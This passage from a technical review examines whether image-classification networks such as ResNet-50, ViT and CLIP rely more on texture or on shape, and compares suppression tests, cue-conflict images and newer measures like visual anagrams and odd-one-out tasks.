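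The choice of photographs probably makes texture look less important than it is. Pictures that a network classifies with great confidence tend to contain several good cues, so the network can still recognise them after losing one. Broad categories also reduce the need for texture, since a dog without visible fur is still clearly a dog, but its breed may be hard to tell. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept, on average across classes, only 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the fine shuffle. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing did in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which people would also associate with a surface pattern.

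An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%, which made the networks look somewhat more fragile. When Burgert and colleagues scored the top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 84.0% of its accuracy without texture and 36.1% without local shape.

### Newer training and other designs

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so training must explain why the modern one kept 61.8% of its accuracy without local shape and the standard one kept 27.6%. The standard network trained for 100 epochs on photographs that were only cropped and flipped. The modern one trained for 600 epochs, with Mixup, CutMix and other alterations added. CutMix pastes in pieces with abrupt edges, much like the seams between shuffled squares, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities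 of this kind could affect their results.

Modern training methods don't guarantee such a gain. EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained using an extra 300 million photographs, kept even less accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 when local shape was removed.

The newer convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT both scored nearly the same as the modern ResNet-50 when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues take ViT's result as evidence against the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented. ViT was more robust to smoothing than the modern ResNet-50, but it had also been pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

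CLIP's transformer came closest to people on three of the four tests and second closest, after EfficientNet, on the fourth, which removed colour. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages a network to represent what a picture is about rather than its surface details. But CLIP also learned from 400 million pictures, hundreds of times as many as the standard ResNet-50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of captions from that of more varied data.

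The training images also affect which cues a network relies on. ResNet-50s trained from scratch on satellite and aerial images lost much more accuracy from smoothing and less from shuffling than those trained on everyday photographs. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' view that the preference for one cue is not built into convolutional networks.

### Whether the tests remove equal amounts

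A fair comparison of texture with shape would remove equal amounts of each. Burgert and colleagues scored how much of each survived, with 1 meaning no change. After smoothing with a bilateral filter, 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape remained. After the fine shuffle, all of the texture remained but only 0.18 of the shape. The network may have lost less accuracy from smoothing partly because about half of the texture was still there.

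These scores measure different things, so they can't simply be used to correct the results. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, although the object is just as recognisable.

Shuffling also adds straight edges to the picture where squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the two-pixel-wide seams of a shuffled photograph onto the intact original. The table shows the accuracy kept with an 8-by-8 grid.

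| Network | Grid lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

They correctly conclude that the new edges do not explain all of the damage, but the lines alone caused about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss and two-thirds of the modern one's. Some of this loss may reflect real damage to shape, because the lines interrupt a few contours. The control did not cover the 6-by-6 grid used in the main test, but that grid's edges probably caused a sizeable part of the 72.4% loss in that test.

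Jiang, Luo and colleagues tried to put the two kinds of removal on a common scale. They described each photograph by simple measurements of how its colours vary at different scales and places, without using a neural network. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 categories, and calculated

J = spread between categories / spread within categories

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

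If J falls from 2 to 0.5 when the photographs are blurred, the SDI is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the separation between categories is lost. When Jiang, Luo and colleagues compared blur with distortion at similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. On this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

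The new alterations may explain the reversal as much as the common scale does. Jiang, Luo and colleagues removed texture with Gaussian blur, which also softens outlines and so removes some local shape. In Burgert and colleagues' scoring, 0.66 of the shape survived Gaussian blur, compared with 0.80 for the bilateral filter. To remove shape, Jiang, Luo and colleagues bent the photographs smoothly instead of shuffling squares. Bending avoids seams but leaves many small parts intact, so it may preserve much of the local shape that Burgert and colleagues found so important.

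An SDI of 0.75 may also not mean the same loss of useful information for blur as for bending. The scale describes each of 800 photographs by up to 512 numbers, and it uses the same photographs to define the separating combinations and to calculate J_original. With so many numbers, some of the original separation may be accidental, and almost any alteration would reduce it. Overall, the suppression tests do not settle the ranking of texture and local shape.

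### Local shape under another name

Part of the disagreement is about what "shape" and "texture" mean. Suppose a network recognises an owl from its round eyes and the scalloped edges of its feathers, wherever they appear in the image. Burgert and colleagues would call these features local shape. But in a cue-conflict image, style transfer would copy many of them onto another object, and an answer of "owl" would count as a texture answer.

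The shuffling results rule out one simple form of texture bias. A network that relied only on the look of fur or feathers should have stayed accurate after the fine shuffle, because each 37-pixel square still shows the surface. BagNet-33 does well on ImageNet using patches slightly smaller than these squares, so small patches can be enough. The standard ResNet-50 must use larger features or the arrangement of small ones, even allowing for the damage done by the seams between squares.

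Yet the network doesn't seem to need the whole object in its proper arrangement, because it kept 83.2% of its accuracy after the coarse shuffle. This is close to the original point about cue-conflict images, that standard networks can classify without using the overall outline much. But people kept even more of their accuracy under the same shuffle, so classifying successfully without global shape doesn't mean that a person or network normally ignores it.

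### Resisting style transfer without using global shape

A high shape-bias score may also reflect local details. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested sensitivity to global shape with an odd-one-out task. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs by matching its Gram matrices, which keeps local patterns but loses their arrangement. People saw all three pictures for 800 milliseconds and picked the most different one. A network's choice was the picture whose final-layer responses were least similar to those for the other two. Guessing would pick the original photograph a third of the time.

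| | Original picked as odd one out | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.5% | not measured in this study |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| SIN-trained ResNet-50 | 52.6% | 81% |
| ViT-S | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| ViT-B | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| ViT-L | 68.5% | 53.8% |

The 81% figure comes from Geirhos and colleagues. The SIN-trained network had by far the highest shape bias of these networks but the worst score on global arrangement. Wen and colleagues conclude that it had learned to use local details that survive a change of style. They also mapped which pixels most affect a network trained on stylized images. In a picture of an owl, the map highlights a single eye, though a few such maps only illustrate the conclusion.

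They also trained separate ResNet-50s for each ability. Adding scrambled pictures as extra classes raised the odd-one-out score to 98.6% but left accuracy on stylized photographs at 24.9%, below the ordinary network's 26.1%. Adding stylized photographs instead raised that accuracy to 52.2% but the odd-one-out score only to 73.3%. Evidently, a network can learn either ability while learning little of the other.

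The odd-one-out test has limits. Only the original is a real photograph, so a network might pick it out because the other two images show signs of computer synthesis. A transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures scored 93.7%, well above people, which suggests that the test doesn't require human-like use of shape. The test also compares internal responses, and a network may represent arrangement without using it to classify.

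*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems. The study used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A network scores only if it classifies both arrangements correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs (1/9 × 1/9).

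Two transformers of the same size had nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but the one trained on labelled photographs named 23.6% of pairs on this test, while the one trained on pictures with text named 77.8%. Adversarial training and training on stylized images both raised shape bias substantially but improved this score little or not at all. Across 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias and this score was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

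If the SIN-trained network relies on an eye or another small part, an attacker could fool it by covering that part or pasting in one from another class. This could help explain why Chen, Li and colleagues fooled it so easily with optimised patches, although nobody has tested whether those patches worked by disrupting such parts. Such reliance would also make the network a poorer stand-in for human vision, which copes well with both the rearranged pieces and changes of style.

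### Measuring bias without style transfer

Kim and colleagues offer another way to measure shape and texture separately. Their shape images are white contours on black, and their texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. The collection has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. For each image, they find the rank r of the correct class among all of the network's answers, and average 1/r:

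sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r_i

If the correct class ranks first on one image and fourth on another, the sensitivity is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the claim that the network does not rely strongly on texture. But the value depends on how hard the chosen shapes and textures are to recognise. Harder textures would lower it and harder shapes would raise it, so the test is better suited to comparing networks than to deciding whether any one of them is biased.

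Adversarially trained ResNet-50s showed no significant change in preference on this test, although their shape bias rises sharply on cue-conflict images. If Kim and colleagues' measure is right, adversarially trained networks may resist added texture for reasons that have little to do with a preference for shape, so their resistance is weaker evidence for the texture-bias explanation.

They also applied Burgert and colleagues' test to ResNet-50s trained in different ways. It did not show the expected shift towards shape in networks trained to favour shape. The test may be at fault, but how much a network suffers when a cue is suppressed is a different property from which cue it prefers when two conflict, and training on stylized images need not change both.

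In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) propose a measure that needs neither style transfer nor a network. They smooth an image so that only its strongest edges remain, then score how similar the result is to the original. Sketches average 0.999 and photographs of dogs 0.699. The score describes how much texture a set of images contains, so it can't show which cue a network prefers.

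In the same paper, Sawada and colleagues try to make a network more shape-biased without retraining its filters. Max-pooling layers keep the strongest response in a small neighbourhood, and they spread the positions in that neighbourhood further apart to cover a wider area. With a newly trained final layer, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes, but fell by 0.9 on sketches and 12.8 on dogs. They interpret this as a shift towards shape, but the drop on sketches doesn't fit that well, and the altered pooling may just have disturbed features that the filters had learned. A direct test of whether the altered network relies more on shape would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

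### Needing a cue and being misled by it

Even a perfect suppression test would not show whether texture attacks work through texture, because a network can classify images correctly without a cue and still be misled by it. Suppose a network identifies animals by their coat when it is visible and by their outline otherwise. If smoothing removes the fur from photographs of cats, the network uses the outline and still classifies them as cats. Its accuracy does not drop, so its measured reliance on texture is zero. But if the cats are given elephant skin, the network uses the skin and classifies every one as an elephant, so its texture bias is 100%.

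Real networks show a milder version of this. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 79.5% of its accuracy without texture, yet the ResNet-50 tested by Hermann and colleagues followed texture four times as often as shape when the two conflicted. The standard ResNet-50 also keeps 92.4% of its accuracy in greyscale, although attacks with false colours often fool networks of this design. Jiang, Luo and colleagues likewise say that the cue-conflict and suppression results need not contradict each other.

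For an attack that adds a misleading texture, a network's response to conflicting cues is more relevant than its response to the removal of a cue. Cue-conflict textures also carry colour and local shape, but this matters less here because the textures used in tAdv and PatchAttack may carry both too. It remains unclear whether the surface pattern, colour or local shape causes the misclassification. An experimenter could test this by giving the elephant skin the colours of the cat's fur and choosing a piece without folds or other distinctive contours. If the network still classified the image as an elephant about as often, the surface pattern itself would be responsible.
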